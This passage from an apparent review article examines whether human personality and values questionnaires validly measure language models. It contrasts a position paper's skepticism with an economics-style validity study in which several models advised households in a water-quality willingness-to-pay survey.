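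This supports the idea that obvious items make models look more consistent than they are. But the new item about conversation also describes someone more extreme, and perhaps more annoying, than a talkative person. Researchers who hide an item's topic this way have to check again what people's answers to the new item measure.

### Should researchers stop using human tests?

*Position* argues that a language model's score on a human questionnaire may not mean what a person's score means. It compares the test to a heart-rate monitor attached to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot had died. Researchers fitted the questionnaires' scoring rules to human answers, so the rules may not hold for a model. The concepts of personality and values may not apply either, because the theories behind them describe differences between people with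 bodies, upbringings and social lives.

The paper adds that a human-like score is weak evidence that a model has a human-like trait. Average scores on one personality test are between 2.89 and 3.66 on a five-point scale, so a model that always answered 3 would look fairly normal. A researcher needs a prediction that would probably fail if the model lacked the trait.

The proposed remedy is to develop tests for AI systems from the start, but researchers would then have to decide whether a model counts as one individual or as a population, and which models form a representative sample when thousands derive from a few originals. New constructs also don't guarantee valid answers. The questionnaire about refusals and disclaimers had items about language models, yet the models' descriptions of themselves hardly matched what people observed. That failure supports the demand for validation but weakens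 the case for blaming human constructs alone.

Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, consider instruments designed for humans more useful. They borrow from economists who ask people what they would pay for things without a market price, such as cleaner rivers. No one knows the correct answer, but economists can check whether answers change when they should. For example, a person's support for a policy should fall as its cost rises.

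Alexander and Kling gave six models a published survey about water quality and had them advise a household on how to vote. At an income of $75,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended voting yes in all 600 trials, even when the policy cost $3,000 a year. The newer Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra recommended yes less often as the price rose. They also passed every other such test the researchers could score, including whether a larger improvement was worth at least as much as a smaller one.

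The objection in *Position* is weaker here because Alexander and Kling do not claim that the models value clean water as people do. They evaluate the models' advice, and advising a household to pay less for a policy that delivers strictly more is a mistake no matter who or what gives the advice. Researchers could apply similar checks to values benchmarks. The last column of the table lists possible tests for a security score.

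| Check | In the water survey | For a security score |
|---|---|---|
| Do answers change as they should? | Support falls as the tax rises | Support for a safety measure falls as its cost rises |
| Do different forms agree? | Votes match the stated maximum payment | Ratings, choices and advice point the same way |
| Do repeated answers agree? | Ten separate votes per question | Repeated requests and careful paraphrases |
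| Do answers match actions? | Not tested | The score predicts how cautiously a model acts on a user's behalf |

A model could pass the first check and still give incorrect advice. The estimated values for Sonnet 5 and Terra were about four and six times the human averages. Haiku's answers also depended on the form of the question. When the researchers asked it for the most a household should pay, its typical answers were between $575 and $1,650, although it had always recommended voting yes at a cost of $3,000. A habit of saying yes could explain this, but the researchers had not yet swapped the order of "yes" and "no" to test it.

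The water survey had no actions to compare with answers, because a model never pays the tax. Researchers who study values can make this comparison by giving a model a task with real tools, such as managing somebody's calendar or files, and recording whether it takes the safer course when that is slower.
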